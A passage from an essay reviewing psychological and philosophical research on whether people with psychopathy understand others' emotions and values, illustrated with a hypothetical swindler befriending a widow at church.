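*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that when participants in a study only watch, a weak response doesn't show that they can't react. They might be paying little attention or have no motivation to respond. In that study, highly psychopathic offenders showed less activity than other offenders in many emotion-related brain regions while they passively viewed unpleasant material. When the researchers asked everyone to increase their emotional response, activity rose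 in all the groups.

Other studies suggest that asking people with psychopathy to imagine what someone else feels does not always produce a normal response. *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* scanned 121 prisoners who looked at pictures of injuries and imagined them happening to themselves or to somebody else. Across the whole group, both instructions increased activity in brain regions involved in perceiving pain. But the paper concludes in its subtitle that, in psychopathy, "imagining another in pain does not evoke empathy". PsyPost's *Psychopathy linked to fear-specific reductions in brain activity when taking another's perspective* reports a study in which psychopathy was associated with weaker brain responses to fear even while participants were deliberately taking someone's perspective. So an instruction may restore some responses and not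 others. Fear would be a significant exception, because someone who doesn't respond to other people's fear lacks one of the ordinary reasons to stop frightening them.

A lack of spontaneous response doesn't necessarily make someone callous, either. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence that autistic people show a similar pattern, responding fairly normally when the instructions encourage them to empathise and abnormally otherwise. Yet autistic people are not known for exploiting others. If both groups need prompting, something else must explain why psychopathic people are so often callous and manipulative, and a lack of empathic concern is the obvious candidate.

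### A theory of nasty minds

In the 1990s, Francesca Happé and Uta Frith suggested that children with conduct problems, such as persistent lying, bullying and stealing, might have a "theory of nasty minds". They understand other people well enough to tease, cheat or lie to them, but do less well in friendly dealings. For example, a boy who torments his sister about her stammer knows that she is ashamed of it, but he may have no idea what would cheer her up.

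Later researchers turned this into a distinction between kinds of behaviour. *Mind Reading Skills and Empathy* (Lonigro, Laghi and colleagues, 2014) separates "nice" theory-of-mind behaviours, which use the skill prosocially, from "nasty" ones in school-aged children. *Nice and Nasty Theory of Mind in Preschool Children* (Ronald, Happé and colleagues, 2005) had already examined how nature and nurture contribute to both kinds in younger children.

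Behaviour is ambiguous evidence for the theory, though, because the boy may know how to cheer his sister up but not want to. To show that his understanding is uneven, a researcher would have to ask him about both kinds of situation and find that he gave worse answers about the friendly ones.

One study came fairly close. It compared three groups among 81 boys aged 11 to 16: boys with conduct problems who were also callous and unemotional, boys with conduct problems alone, and typically developing boys. The callous boys were worse at working out what characters in a film were thinking and feeling. But they did as well as the others on a separate task about how other people see antisocial acts, and they mentioned thoughts and feelings as often when describing someone. The researchers concluded that the callous boys could represent mental states but were less likely to adjust their conclusions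 to the particular person. This fits the theory of nasty minds, but the two tasks differed in many ways besides friendliness, and the antisocial one may have been easier.

Some children with conduct problems seem to misread people more generally. In *Children with Behavioural Problems Misinterpret the Emotions and Intentions of Others*, Wells, Hunnikin and colleagues compared 93 children with behavioural problems to 44 typically developing children and reached the conclusion in their title. The typically developing children were about a year older on average, which probably gave them some advantage.

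The theory is largely untested in adult offenders. Karoğlu, Ferguson and Ó Ciardha (2021), in *Theory of Mind in Offending*, reviewed 28 studies and recommended that future studies examine the content of offenders' theory of mind. Here, that would mean studying what offenders believe about other people, as well as how many test questions they answer correctly.

### Learning only where it pays

If the spontaneity account is correct and personal gain works as a prompt, a person with psychopathy probably learns less about the people he exploits than a friend would. A friend who talks to the widow on fifty Sundays will notice things without looking for them, such as which hymn makes the widow cry and which committee she refuses to join. The fraudster may consider what the widow is thinking only on the five Sundays when he wants something. He then has a tenth as many observations, and they are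 a biased sample because the subject was money each time.

His model of her could therefore be accurate where that helps him and lack detail elsewhere. He might predict very well whether she will sign a form but have no idea which side of a divided congregation she would join. Of the four levels, he would have what he needs of levels one and two and very little of level three.

The inference is weaker for a patient con artist. If he thinks anything about the widow might prove useful, he has a reason to notice the hymn too, and he may watch her more closely than a friend who takes her for granted. Selective learning is also not peculiar to psychopathy, since most tenants know what their landlord thinks about late rent and little else about him. (Whether an AI would learn this selectively is a separate question.)

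No study appears to have tested the inference, but a few have come close. Karoğlu and colleagues describe work by Elsegood and Duff, who compared 46 sexual offenders against children with 46 non-offenders. The offenders were worse at reading adults' mental states but not significantly worse at reading children's. Selective learning would produce this pattern, but Elsegood and Duff weren't studying psychopathy, and the offenders might have turned to children because they already found adults hard to read.

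PsyPost's *Aggressive and psychopathic tendencies linked to persistent but distorted beliefs* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to shoot as the probability of a gun varied. Those who shot more often also tended to see more hostility in ambiguous faces. Both aggressiveness and psychopathic traits were related to how participants learned what to expect. The experiment covered only hostility, but it suggests that a manipulator's understanding of other people could be partly wrong as well as incomplete, and that he might be slow to correct it.

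To test the inference, researchers could let participants get to know someone, pay them for predicting how she spends her money, and then give them a surprise test on her friendships or her faith. If the inference is right, participants high in psychopathy should predict her spending about as well as the others do but score clearly worse on the surprise test.

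## Do people with psychopathy know what others consider right and wrong?

Researchers have often asked people with psychopathy whether acts are right or wrong. These experiments test their understanding of values more directly than tests of reading faces or inferring beliefs do. But researchers have not tested what people with psychopathy know about a particular acquaintance's faith or friendships.

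People with psychopathy mostly give the same answers as everyone else to questions about right and wrong. They know which acts other people condemn, and they seem able to distinguish harming someone from breaching etiquette. On average, they are slightly more willing to accept harm to others, and they may be less bothered by frightening people. None of these experiments tested whether they can tell what a particular person values.

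Suppose a researcher questions the man at the widow's church about her promise to her late husband never to touch the savings. The researcher could ask whether he thinks it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has died, whether most people think it is wrong, or whether the widow would do it. The first question tests his own judgment, the second his knowledge of the social rule, and the third his knowledge of one woman. He might think promises to the dead are nonsense and still know that most people disagree. He might also know what most people think but not know that the widow has privately decided her husband would have released her from the promise. In the experiments, researchers mostly ask the first kind of question, sometimes the second and never the third.

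### Pyjamas in a restaurant

Many early claims about psychopathy and morality rest on the moral/conventional distinction. It separates moral violations, such as pulling a classmate's hair, which are wrong whatever the rules say, from conventional violations, such as talking in class, which are wrong only because a rule forbids them. In the usual task, a researcher describes an act and asks whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three say that talking would then be fine but that pulling hair would still be wrong.

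In 1995, Blair gave the task to a small group of psychiatric patients, whom *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes as people in the legal category "Psychopathic Disorder". They tended to say that none of the acts would be acceptable, no matter who allowed it. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser write in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* that adult psychopaths will typically judge, for example, that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant and hitting a waiter for no reason are equally forbidden.

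Blair's patients judged wearing pyjamas as they judged assault, as wrong even if the owner permitted it. This doesn't fit a common explanation, that people who feel nothing for victims can't see suffering as a reason against hurting someone, apart from the rule that forbids it. A man who saw only the rule should make the opposite mistake and say that hitting the waiter is fine if the owner permits it.

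The patients may have been trying to look good. A patient whose release depends on his doctors has a reason to condemn everything, and Blair's task let him do so because he could answer each question separately. In that case, the result doesn't show whether he could tell the two kinds of act apart. It might still show a gap in his knowledge, since someone who insists that wearing pyjamas would be wrong even with the owner's permission sounds odd rather than virtuous.

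Cima and colleagues add two other objections. Researchers had written the scenarios for children, so nobody knew how adult psychopaths would do on an adult version. And young people with psychopathic traits seem to err in the other direction, calling most acts permissible, which is hard to explain if the same emotional deficit causes both patterns. According to a summary by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits show more kinds of abnormal moral reasoning than adults with such traits. The summary suggests that the adults may have matured or just become better at presenting themselves.

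### Taking away the reason to condemn everything

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, 2012) changed the task so that participants could no longer do well by condemning every act. They told participants how many of the acts were conventional violations and made them choose which ones.

For example, suppose the researcher lists ten acts and says that five are conventional. A man who wants to seem strict can't put all ten in the moral group. If he puts wearing the pyjamas there, he has to leave out something worse, perhaps hitting the waiter, and he then looks callous. He makes the best impression by sorting the acts correctly, which he can do only if he knows the difference.

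The participants were 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but some individual facets of psychopathy helped to explain performance, as did other variables. So the result doesn't rule out that men with particular psychopathic traits find the distinction harder. Hauser and colleagues later found that the four facets of Hare's checklist had contrasting relationships with decisions in moral dilemmas, and a total score can hide such differences.

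The study had 109 participants, so it is good evidence against the severe deficit that Blair's result seemed to show, but weak evidence against a small one.

The new version also changed what the task measures. The researchers had fixed the correct answers in advance, so participants had to know how other people classify the acts. A prisoner who thought all morality was convention could still have got full marks. The study is therefore weak evidence about participants' own morality, but it is some of the best evidence that psychopathic offenders know the social rule.

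### "Know right from wrong but don't care"

The title of a 2010 study by Cima and colleagues, "Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care," has become a slogan for the view that psychopaths understand morality and ignore it. The study used dilemmas in which harming someone would have good results overall. In the best known, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can pull a switch to send it down another track, where it would kill one person. In another, you can push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Most people find the switch more acceptable than the push, though one person dies either way.

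In one study, 14 psychopathic offenders (with PCL-R scores of at least 26), 23 other offenders from the same Dutch forensic hospital and 35 men with no criminal convictions considered 21 dilemmas. For each one, they answered yes or no to "Would you do this?" All three groups were more willing to cause harm from a distance than by physical contact, with no significant difference between the groups. They also gave similar answers when asked directly how important it is to keep a promise to a friend or not to steal.

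"Would you?" asks what a man would do, so his answer need not reflect what he considers right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports an experiment with 102 students in which those with more psychopathic traits gave different answers to "Would you?" but not to "Is it acceptable?". The dilemmas also have no agreed solution, as Cima and colleagues acknowledge, so matching most people's answers doesn't make a man's answers correct. It does show that he responds to the same features of a situation as they do, such as whether he would have to touch the victim.

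The groups were also too small for their similarity to mean much. With 14 psychopathic men and 35 men from outside the hospital, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was at least about 0.9 standard deviations. On average, the psychopathic men were more willing to cause the harm in 8 of the 11 dilemmas about personally harming one person to benefit others. In four of those, the difference was between 20 and 40%. Cima and colleagues note that these differences were not significant because answers varied so much within each group. The yes-or-no format may also have hidden some differences, since another experiment found that psychopathic traits were more closely related to moral judgments on a continuous scale than to yes-or-no judgments.

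The experiment gives even less support to the claim that psychopaths "don't care", because it didn't measure whether the men cared about the people in the dilemmas. Cima and colleagues infer this from the men's crimes and flat emotions. In a separate stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopathic men. But a man who stays calm under stress may still care about others. The crimes don't distinguish the psychopathic men from the other offenders either, since 29% of the psychopathic men were in the hospital for murder, compared with 35% of the other offenders.

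A man who knows that stealing is wrong and steals anyway might not care, or he might persuade himself that this victim deserved it. He might also act on impulse and regret it, which is a serious possibility because impulsivity is part of psychopathy. Highly psychopathic prisoners in Radecki's study reported lower empathic concern, which is better evidence of indifference than anything in Cima's experiment. Many psychopathic people may still know right from wrong and not care, but Cima's results are merely compatible with that claim.

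### Accidents

*Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* (Young, Koenigs and colleagues, 2012) did find a difference. The researchers suspected that earlier studies had missed it because they used only intentional harms, which anyone can condemn on the intention alone. If psychopathic people are less affected by what happens to victims, their judgments should differ from other people's when someone causes terrible harm by accident.

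In one of the study's 48 scenarios, Grace is touring a chemical plant and puts white powder in her friend's coffee. The powder is either sugar or poison, and its label leads Grace to believe it is one or the other, so the scenario has four versions. Each participant read one version of every scenario and rated the action in each from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally acceptable). The table shows the average ratings given by 20 prisoners with PCL-R scores of at least 30 and 25 with scores of 20 or less.

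| What Grace believes | What happens | Psychopathic prisoners | Other prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is poison | Her friend dies | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| It is poison | Her friend is fine | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| It is sugar | Her friend dies | 4.63 | 3.84 |
| It is sugar | Her friend is fine | 6.17 | 6.02 |

The two groups agreed closely except about accidents, which the psychopathic prisoners judged more acceptable. This difference was only borderline significant across participants, but it appeared in 37 of the 48 scenarios, so it was not due to a few unusual ones. Young and colleagues think the psychopathic prisoners failed to appreciate the emotional side of the victim's experience.

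It is debatable whether this counts as a moral mistake. Grace had every reason to think the powder was sugar, and many people would decide on reflection that she did nothing wrong. The psychopathic prisoners may have been the more consistent judges. But someone who wants to manipulate people has to know how they react, even when their reactions are unreasonable. If the man at the church loses some of the widow's money through bad luck, he may be surprised by how much she blames him. The experiment doesn't show that he would be, because the researchers never asked the prisoners to predict how other people would judge Grace.

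### Frightening people

*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) argues that researchers had been testing the wrong kind of harm. A participant can know by rote that hurting people is forbidden, but judging how bad it is to frighten someone may depend more on understanding what fear is like.

In Cardinale and Marsh's first study, 40 students and other local people rated how acceptable it would be to say various things, such as "You better watch your back". Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits found the frightening statements more acceptable (a correlation of 0.35). Their scores were not significantly related to how much weight they gave to harm on a separate questionnaire. Because these two measures differ in many ways, Cardinale and Marsh then wrote dilemmas in which the victim suffers physical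 harm, fear, both or neither. Over three studies, they found that psychopathic traits affected judgments about causing fear but had little effect on judgments about physical harm.

The first study also asked how the statements would make people feel, which tests understanding more directly. Participants with more psychopathic traits were somewhat worse at recognizing that frightening statements would frighten someone else, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .074). They were significantly less likely to say that they would be frightened themselves. This could explain the moral difference, because someone who isn't scared by a threat may not see why making one is so bad. Cardinale and Marsh quote an imprisoned sex offender who knew that his victims were frightened but claimed not to understand it: "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant."

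If he was telling the truth, he could recognise his victims' fear but misunderstood why it mattered to them. That would put him at level one on this subject but below level three. But one offender's explanation of his own crimes is poor evidence. The two studies described here each had about 40 participants, recruited in and around a university, and need to be repeated with prisoners.

### Brain scans

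Some people with psychopathy may reach ordinary moral judgments differently from other people. Cima and colleagues describe a study by Andrea Glenn and others, who scanned people as they judged moral dilemmas like those in Cima's study. The psychopathic participants gave the same answers as the rest, but they had less activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions, and more in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in deliberate reasoning. One interpretation is that they relied more on reasoning and less on emotion to reach those answers.

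In a much larger study, 245 male prisoners read words and phrases such as "murder", "charity" and "euthanasia" and pressed a button to say whether each was wrong. Men with higher PCL-R scores showed less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex when they considered controversial items, the reverse of what Glenn found. They also showed less activity in the temporoparietal junction, which helps people work out others' intentions.

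Men with higher psychopathy scores also said more often that things like murder, lying and slavery were not wrong. This was related to Factor 2 (impulsive and antisocial conduct) but not to Factor 1 (which includes charm and callousness). The researchers concluded that psychopaths may have trouble distinguishing right from wrong, but they had asked the men for their own opinions and told them there were no right answers. A man who says that lying isn't wrong may still know that most people disagree.

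*Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* (Lenzen, Donges and colleagues, 2021) pooled 45 brain-imaging experiments on morality, empathy and theory of mind. It found reduced activity in several regions, including the amygdala, and increased activity in others. Both the moral and empathy tasks contributed to this pattern, so it isn't evidence of a specifically moral difference, and unusual brain activity doesn't show what someone knows.

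### How large are the differences on average?

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants in total. Their main analysis covered two kinds of test. In the first, participants decide what to do in dilemmas like the trolley problem. In the second, they choose or rank reasons. For example, a man can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug, and participants say which considerations matter most in deciding whether he should. Marshall and colleagues left out the moral/conventional task.

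Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.14 with atypical answers (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22). The correlation was 0.16 for decisions, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in them, and 0.10 for reasoning, which was not statistically significant (p = .11). These estimates may be too high, because the average correlation was 0.18 in published studies but 0.03 in unpublished ones. However, that difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and there were only seven unpublished samples. Results also varied widely, mostly because of real differences between the studies.

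In the dilemmas, an "atypical" answer meant being willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Philosophers call this answer utilitarian, and many of them think it is correct. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, point out that it is also ambiguous, since a participant might push the man off the bridge because he cares a lot about the other five or because he doesn't much mind killing someone.

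The method they review, the CNI model, separates these explanations by varying the dilemma. In one example, the participant runs a hospital where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, a medicine would stop the virus from spreading but kill her, so a norm against killing forbids giving it. In the other two, she will die unless the hospital sends her home, so a norm of care requires moving her, though this might spread the virus. Within each pair, the virus is either deadly to children and old people or causes only stomach cramps. A participant is sensitive to consequences if his answers change with the danger to others, and to norms if they change with what the norm requires. If he generally prefers acting or doing nothing, he gives the same answer in all four versions.

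In a newer study that PsyPost describes, every measure of psychopathy was associated with lower sensitivity to moral norms. Only one, fearless dominance, was significantly related to sensitivity to consequences. So people with psychopathic traits probably choose the utilitarian option because they give less weight to the rule against harming someone, not because they care more about saving lives. This makes the small difference in Marshall's pooled results look more like a difference in concern than in knowledge.

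The same method offers the most direct test of whether people with psychopathic traits understand society's standards but reject them. *Psychopathy and Moral Dilemma Judgments* examined participants' own standards and what they believed society considers right or wrong, and found that both differed with psychopathy. If this is right, the slogan "know right from wrong but don't care" is incomplete, because people with these traits also have a somewhat different picture of what others think.

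People with psychopathy may assume that other people are like themselves, as most of us do to some extent. Their idea of what others think may also be no less accurate than anyone else's. To find out, researchers would have to compare each participant's guess about society's views with a survey of people's actual views.

### From people in general to one person

The four levels of understanding concern another person's values, so a test of someone's own judgments doesn't strictly measure any of them. The table below shows which levels the main studies test.

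| Study | What participants had to judge | Whose values | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blair | Whether acts would be wrong if someone in authority allowed them | Their own, or whatever they thought would look good | None clearly |
| Aharoni and colleagues | Which acts are wrong only by convention | People in general | One |
| Cima and colleagues | What they would do in dilemmas | Their own | None |
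| Young and colleagues | How acceptable harms and accidents are | Their own | None |
| Cardinale and Marsh | How acceptable threats are, and what a listener would feel | Their own, and a typical listener's | One, for the question about the listener |
| Scans of 245 prisoners | Whether things like lying are wrong | Their own | None |
| *Psychopathy and Moral Dilemma Judgments* | What they and society consider right in dilemmas | Their own, and people in general | Two, but only for people in general |

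A person's own judgments can still help him understand others. The man at the church can guess whether a lie would upset the widow by asking himself whether it would upset him. This works if they have similar values, and the small correlations suggest that many psychopathic people's moral judgments are ordinary enough for it to work fairly often. It would mislead him about fear and perhaps about harm. In a second analysis of 4,294 people, Marshall and colleagues found that those higher in psychopathy gave less weight to harm in their moral judgments (a correlation of −0.26). Such a person, using himself as a guide, would tend to underestimate how much his victim objects to people getting hurt.

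Knowing the social rule also helps him somewhat, since most people don't want to be robbed and think promises should be kept. But people who share these rules differ in how they rank them and why they hold them. Marshall and colleagues cite research in which social liberals cared mainly about harm and fairness, while social conservatives also cared about loyalty, authority and purity. He can know what the average churchgoer thinks about loyalty without knowing whether the widow would follow her friends to a new church.

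No study appears to have tested level three directly in people with psychopathy. Tests of moral reasoning come closest in content, but participants in them judge which reasons matter to themselves, not to someone else. Researchers could adapt these tests fairly cheaply by playing prisoners a recording of a stranger's reasoning about the stolen drug and asking them to predict her verdicts on new dilemmas. Prisoners who knew only the social rule would predict the same verdicts for every stranger, while those who understood her reasons would predict more accurately. Researchers could then check whether accuracy fell as psychopathy scores rose.

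## Can someone understand a value without being moved by it?

In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), Hervey Cleckley compared the psychopath to a colour-blind man who uses colour words correctly but has no idea what he is missing. Cleckley would have expected psychopathic prisoners to fail at predicting a stranger's verdicts, no matter how much of her reasoning they had heard.

Cleckley was probably too pessimistic. Someone who has felt grief can use that experience to understand a widow's grief and still not care what happens to her. It is much less clear how well he could understand a value if he had never felt anything like it. He could learn a good deal from what people do and say, but would probably make more mistakes in unfamiliar situations. People with psychopathy seem to fall in between, with some of the relevant feelings intact and others weak or missing.

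### Cleckley's colour-blind patient

Sackris says in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that the comparison comes from Cleckley's description of one patient, though Cleckley says much the same about psychopaths in general later in his own book. Love, horror, goodness and beauty could not move this man. He also couldn't see that they moved other people, and nobody could explain it to him, because he had no experience to compare it with. "He can repeat the words and say glibly that he understands," Cleckley wrote, but he had no way of realising that he didn't understand.

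A man might be unmoved by hymns and still notice that a widow cries at one of them. So psychopaths' indifference to a value doesn't show that they can't see that it moves others, and the evidence suggests that they can. People with more psychopathic traits are, on average, only slightly worse at working out what others think and feel. And a swindler would have no reason to promise the widow that a share of the profits will go to her church's mission unless he saw that the church mattered to her.

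Larsen (2020), in *Psychopathy as moral blindness*, quotes a more modest version that Robert Hare published in 1993. Hare's colour-blind driver stops at red lights because he has learned that the stop signal is at the top. He manages so well that even people who know him may not notice anything wrong, and he would have trouble only at a traffic light mounted sideways.

Hare also quotes the sex offender who said he didn't really understand his victims' fear. The man could name their feeling, but his own memories of being frightened misled him about how bad it was for them. Yet he noticed that he was missing something, which Cleckley thought impossible. People who are literally colour-blind often find out too, usually by failing a test that other people pass.

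Some other evidence fits Cleckley better. Chang and colleagues report that young people with callous traits show the largest deficits in cognitive empathy when parents or teachers fill in the questionnaires. When the young people rate themselves, the deficit is small or absent. They may be unaware of their deficit, or their parents and teachers may give a child who lies and bullies low ratings on everything.

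### Simulation and theory

Suppose the man at the church wants to know how the widow would react if someone offered to buy her husband's tools. He could imagine being in her place, see how he feels about the offer, and assume she would feel the same. Philosophers call this simulation. Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed the idea in the 1980s as an account of how we understand other minds.

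Simulation provides the main argument that understanding requires feeling. If we grasp other people's values by imagining ourselves in their situation, we need responses like theirs. A man who has never grieved can imagine the workshop, the tools and the buyer in perfect detail, but he feels no reluctance to sell, so he concludes that she will take the money if the price is fair.

The rival view is that we understand others through a theory, a set of general beliefs about what people want and do. The man might know that widows often keep their husbands' things and that people who have kept something for years tend to refuse the first offer. He can learn this by watching people, asking them questions or reading novels, without sharing their feelings.

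A colour-blind scientist can learn in the same way which objects people call red. If she has only memorised that tomatoes and fire engines are red, she won't know whether a new scarf is red. But if she has an instrument that measures the light an object reflects, and knows which readings match the objects people call red, she can classify the scarf correctly too. No instrument measures loyalty, so someone who wants to learn about the widow's loyalty has to rely on her behaviour and her explanations, and she may not be able to explain it very well.

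| How he knows her values | Familiar cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, with feelings like hers | Usually right | Usually right, unless he has misunderstood her situation |
| Simulation, without the relevant feeling | Wrong, unless he has also learned the answer | Wrong in a consistent direction, such as underestimating how much a loss hurts |
| A list of what she has done before | Right | A guess |
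| A theory of why she does it | Right | Right where the theory covers the case, but slow, and wrong where the theory leaves something out |

Most of us presumably use both methods. A psychopathic person could too, so the dispute is about how far a theory can make up for missing feelings.

In their first study, Cardinale and Marsh found that people's predictions of their own fear statistically accounted for some of the link between psychopathic traits and tolerance of threats (p = .044). This is what we'd expect if people judge threats by consulting their own reactions. But if they relied on nothing else, psychopathic traits should be as strongly related to their predictions of a listener's fear as to predictions of their own. Psychopathic traits had a correlation of −0.29 with predictions of the listener's fear and −0.38 with predictions of their own. Perhaps some participants used general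 knowledge to make up for the fear they lacked, but with only 40 people, such a small gap could easily be due to chance.

In the study that asked prisoners to sort moral violations from conventional ones, intelligence explained 54% of the variance in performance, as the philosopher Neil Levy points out in *Psychopaths and blame*. Prisoners with higher scores on the affective facet of Hare's checklist did worse. Levy suggests that intelligent prisoners could infer how other people use moral words, and that the men had to rely on their own reactions when this failed. If he is right, inference can make up for much, but not all, of the missing feeling.

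Someone who relies on theory should also struggle when they have a lot to keep track of. Chang and colleagues describe a study in which adults with psychopathy could tell that a cartoon character loved an object but struggled to judge whether one character loved the same object as another. In a different study, callous adolescents were worse than others at judging the characters' feelings in a 15-minute film of a dinner party. These results fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence because harder tasks also bring out differences in attention and intelligence.

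### Feeling without caring

Even if we can't understand a value without feeling, we may be able to understand it without caring about the person who holds it. Suppose the swindler's own wife died ten years ago. He remembers how people stopped mentioning her after a month and how grateful he was to the one neighbour who didn't. So he asks the widow about her husband every Sunday, and then he sells her the fund. He has been moved by grief and may understand hers better than the pastor does, but he doesn't mind robbing her.

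The argument from simulation therefore puts a limit only on people who lack the feelings in question. It gives us no reason to expect someone who has them to be kind. (A torturer who works out what would hurt most by imagining it done to himself is simulating too.)

A defender of the link between understanding and caring could reply that vividly imagining someone's pain makes us feel some of it, which tends to make us want to help. That may be true of most people, but the swindler can stop imagining his victim's grief once he knows what to say, or think about something else if it starts to bother him.

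### Explaining a value and extending it

In an influential 2009 account, the philosopher Alison Hills says that someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, give that explanation in his own words, and draw the right conclusion from the reasons. He can also do this for similar cases in which the details differ. If a friend you trust tells you that eating meat is wrong, you might come to know that it is wrong without being able to do any of this.

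Hills was writing about understanding morality, but level three, knowing the widow's reasons well enough to judge new cases, consists of much the same abilities. None of them is itself a feeling. The swindler understands her gratitude in this sense, whether or not it moves him, if he can explain that she gives out of gratitude to the women who sat with her and can work out that she will follow them to the new church.

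The difficulty is knowing which cases are similar. In 1981, John McDowell argued that the things people call by an evaluative word may have nothing in common that an outsider could describe without seeing the point of the word. The widow might think it disloyal to let anyone sit in her husband's chair or to laugh too loudly at a party, yet see nothing disloyal in giving away all his clothes. The swindler couldn't predict from a list of these verdicts what she will think about selling the car, because he would have to see what her loyalty is about.

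This is a serious problem for someone who has only a list, but less so for someone who can see the point of loyalty without being loyal, and McDowell's argument allows for such a person. It may also be possible to learn the pattern from a very large number of examples without being able to state it, which is one reason systems trained on text are interesting here.

Levy imagines an anthropologist who sees the point of the rules of the community she studies but doesn't accept them. She knows all the rules but follows them only because the people around her do, and she stops when she goes home. Levy uses her to argue that keeping track of other people's moral words isn't moral knowledge, since she doesn't share their beliefs. That seems right, but a swindler has little need for moral knowledge. To exploit the widow's promise to her husband, he has to know that she thinks it binds her, but he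 doesn't have to agree.

Levy's example of the anthropologist suggests that we can understand values we don't hold. It doesn't show that someone with no similar feelings could understand them, because the anthropologist presumably has loyalties and griefs of her own to compare with those of the people she studies.

### Moral words in inverted commas

Much of the philosophical debate about psychopaths concerns whether they make moral judgments at all. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that anyone who judges an act to be right will be motivated to do it, unless he is irrational. A psychopath who calls stealing wrong and feels no reluctance to steal looks like a counterexample. Smith replies that such a person uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean something like "what other people call wrong", and so doesn't really judge stealing to be wrong.

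Smith, too, argues by analogy with colour. He imagines a person blind from birth who has a machine that lets her feel the colours of objects through her skin. She applies colour words as reliably as anyone, but philosophers still disagree about whether she has fully mastered them. So a psychopath's correct use of moral words doesn't by itself show that he makes real moral judgments.

In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong describes an attempt to test this. He and his collaborators showed prisoners words such as "murder" and measured whether the words automatically made their next responses more negative. This happened in men low in psychopathy. In men high in psychopathy, words for moral wrongs had a much weaker effect or none, though unpleasant things unrelated to morality affected them normally. The responses took less than a second, so the men could hardly have faked them.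 Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that highly psychopathic men can state moral rules but don't appreciate them.

This conclusion may not follow, because he modelled the method on tests for implicit racial bias, which can show that someone who sincerely believes in equality has automatic reactions that conflict with it. By the same reasoning, a man could sincerely believe that murder is wrong without having any automatic reaction to the word. A homicide detective, for example, might lose the reaction after twenty years in the job and still believe that murder is wrong.

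Jesse Prinz thinks moral judgments consist of emotional reactions, and he agrees with Smith that psychopaths don't really make moral judgments. Larsen builds on Prinz's theory but rejects this conclusion, because psychopaths do have emotions and mostly give ordinary answers to moral questions. He compares them to people with very poor eyesight, who can still tell light from dark. He thinks a psychopath can tell from a faint feeling of disapproval that something is wrong, but not how wrong it is. He therefore predicts that psychopaths will distinguish less between degrees of wrongness than other people do.

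The ratings of Grace and the white powder allow a rough check of this prediction. The psychopathic prisoners' average ratings covered a slightly wider range than the other prisoners', not a narrower one. This is only weak evidence against Larsen, because the scenarios weren't designed to compare lesser and greater wrongs, and people with weak feelings can still use all of a seven-point scale.

Even if Smith is right, that would matter little to the widow, because a man who uses "wrong" to mean "what other people call wrong" still has to know what they call wrong.

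### Is the defect in reason or in feeling?

In 2002, Shaun Nichols used evidence about psychopaths to argue against moral rationalism, the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason. He argued that psychopaths have a defective grasp of morality, as Blair's experiment on the moral/conventional distinction seemed to show, even though they reason about as well as other people. If so, the defect must come from their emotions, and reason alone isn't enough to grasp morality.

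Rationalists have several replies. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, concludes that the evidence is compatible with rationalism. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, denies that psychopaths reason well, at least about what to do. Levy's paper gives an example of such poor reasoning, a prisoner who told interviewers he planned to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he had no qualifications for any of these jobs. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, says that responding to reasons involves feelings, so a defect in feeling can also be a defect in reason.

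Maibom's reply doesn't help much with con artists. A man who spends months winning a congregation's trust can plan, so poor planning doesn't explain any failure to grasp the widow's values. Coates's reply would cover him, but accepting it means giving up the sharp contrast between reason and feeling that made the dispute seem important to whether understanding needs feeling.

David Shoemaker argues that psychopaths aren't criminally responsible for the harm they do, because their emotional deficiency makes them insensitive to moral reasons. Finlay (2011) replies in *The Selves and the Shoemaker* that this argument depends on ambiguous terms, including "insensitive", and that it either switches between their meanings or conflicts with the evidence. For example, a man might be insensitive to a victim's fear because he doesn't recognise it as a reason to stop, or because he recognises it but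 gives it no weight. He lacks understanding only in the first case.

Levy gives a separate argument for excusing many psychopaths, based on how people imagine their own past and future. He thinks some psychopaths are so stuck in the present that they can't understand what it is to have plans, or what someone loses when they wreck her plans. His examples include a man who conned and robbed elderly women and said they "got their money's worth" out of him.

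That remark could just as easily be an excuse. A swindler who tells a widow that his fund will pay her granddaughter's college fees knows that she has plans, because he built the lie around them. Levy accepts that his argument may not apply to psychopaths who can pursue long-term goals.

### Do philosophers choose convenient findings?

In 2017, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths warned that philosophers had repeatedly misread or simplified the research on psychopaths in ways that suited their conclusions about responsibility. They examined how philosophers used case studies, the moral/conventional task, experiments on learned fear, and tests of recognising emotions in faces. Sackris notes that they thought philosophers were too fond of Blair's work in particular, and lists Nichols and Prinz among those who took it to show that psychopaths can't make moral judgments.

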